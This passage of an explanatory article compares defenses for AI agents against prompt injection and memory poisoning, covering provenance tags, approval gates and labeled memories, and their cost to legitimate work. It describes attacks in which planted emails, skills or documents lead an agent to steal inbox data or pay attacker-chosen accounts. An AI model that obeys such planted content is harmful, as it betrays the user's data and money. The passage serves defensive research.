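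The researchers have preregistered a full study with at least 200 runs per condition and 50 harmless tasks to measure the defense's effect on ordinary work. In late November 2026, Motwani still said their argument for gates outside the model lacked measurements from multiple models. A test of the whole design might also need a new benchmark, since Wang and colleagues found none in their catalog that evaluates a complete chain of provenance.

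### Tagging everything the model can see

The gate would probably have stopped the theft from Alice's inbox, but it would also have stopped the tax summary. Both emails come from a session that has loaded the skill, so both carry the group member's tag. The skill would need approval every morning to fetch the news. Alice could add the group member to her trusted sources, but then the agent would trust anything that person sent from the same device. The paper describes no way to mark one reviewed skill as safe.

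*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tested a narrower check on 13 constructed cases that mixed trusted and untrusted text. The user wanted something legitimate in each case, but blocking every sensitive action with untrusted text in its context stopped all 13. Checking the source of each important argument, such as a payment's recipient, allowed nine of the legitimate actions and still blocked every value the attacker supplied. In some cases the system had to replace the attacker's value with one from a trusted bill. Attribution can be wrong, however, and by default *MemLineage* trusts a memory with no record of its origin. Sleeper Channels refuses in that situation, which is safer but blocks more work.

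A hook can check a shell command before it starts, but the theorem also needs a record of every tagged file the command reads or writes. The paper requires a sandbox but doesn't specify one that collects this information. Flowsh collects it in a tested system, and its labels stay on files between sessions, but it doesn't cover an agent's memories or chat channels.

The specification also seems to contradict itself about memory. It requires a gate for any action whose effects outlast the session, and it forbids any state change that isn't on its list of permitted kinds. Saving a memory is not on the list, so a literal reading would forbid it, yet the email example depends on the agent saving one. The intended rule is presumably that the agent may save memories freely as long as the tags go with them.

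### What owner approval can and cannot repair

A supplier may well send a new account number by email, and approval lets the agent use it. In Sleeper Channels, each approval works once, for one action with particular inputs, arguments and destination. This prevents an attacker from reusing it, but the owner also needs a new approval for next month's payment to the same supplier.

Motwani's system instead stores an approved value as the user's own statement, so each outside fact requires one exchange with the user. With no attacker present, the assistant completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user. That figure depends on a user who always knows the right answer. Sleeper Channels would need more exchanges because its questions to the user are about actions rather than facts.

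An approval also lasts in *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), but only for the exact value and tool. It isn't tied to a purpose or a date, so the agent could later use an approved account number for a payment the user didn't have in mind. Jiang and colleagues proved in Lean that untrusted memories can influence the agent only through what the approval prompts display, which leaves the approver as the weak point. In the paper's tests, small models acting as the approver let no attacks through. But with one agent model, replacing an ideal approver with one of the small models lowered the main score for useful work from 90 to 50.

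An approver can also confirm only what they know. Alice can tell that she doesn't recognize an address, but she may have no way to check whether a supplier's new account number is real. In such cases, Louck would let the action go ahead without her if two independent trusted sources, such as a company register and a bank, confirm the value.

Maloyan and Namiot want the prompt to show everything the approval covers, but they concede that people make mistakes with long prompts. Their prompt could be very long, because the inputs include everything that has been in the context since the session began. The owner would also have to approve routine emails, and would probably become less careful, as Anthropic's testers did.

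Refusing an approval doesn't remove the stranger's note from memory either, so the agent may retrieve it again the next day. Labels are more useful for this than the approval prompt. When Motwani withdrew the malicious documents at the end of each run, 67–93% of the planted items that undefended agents had saved were still in memory, because the agents' notes recorded no source. With labels, none remained. The test didn't count how many legitimate memories were removed with them. Some probably would be, because a fact the agent noted in the same session as a malicious document shares the document's label.
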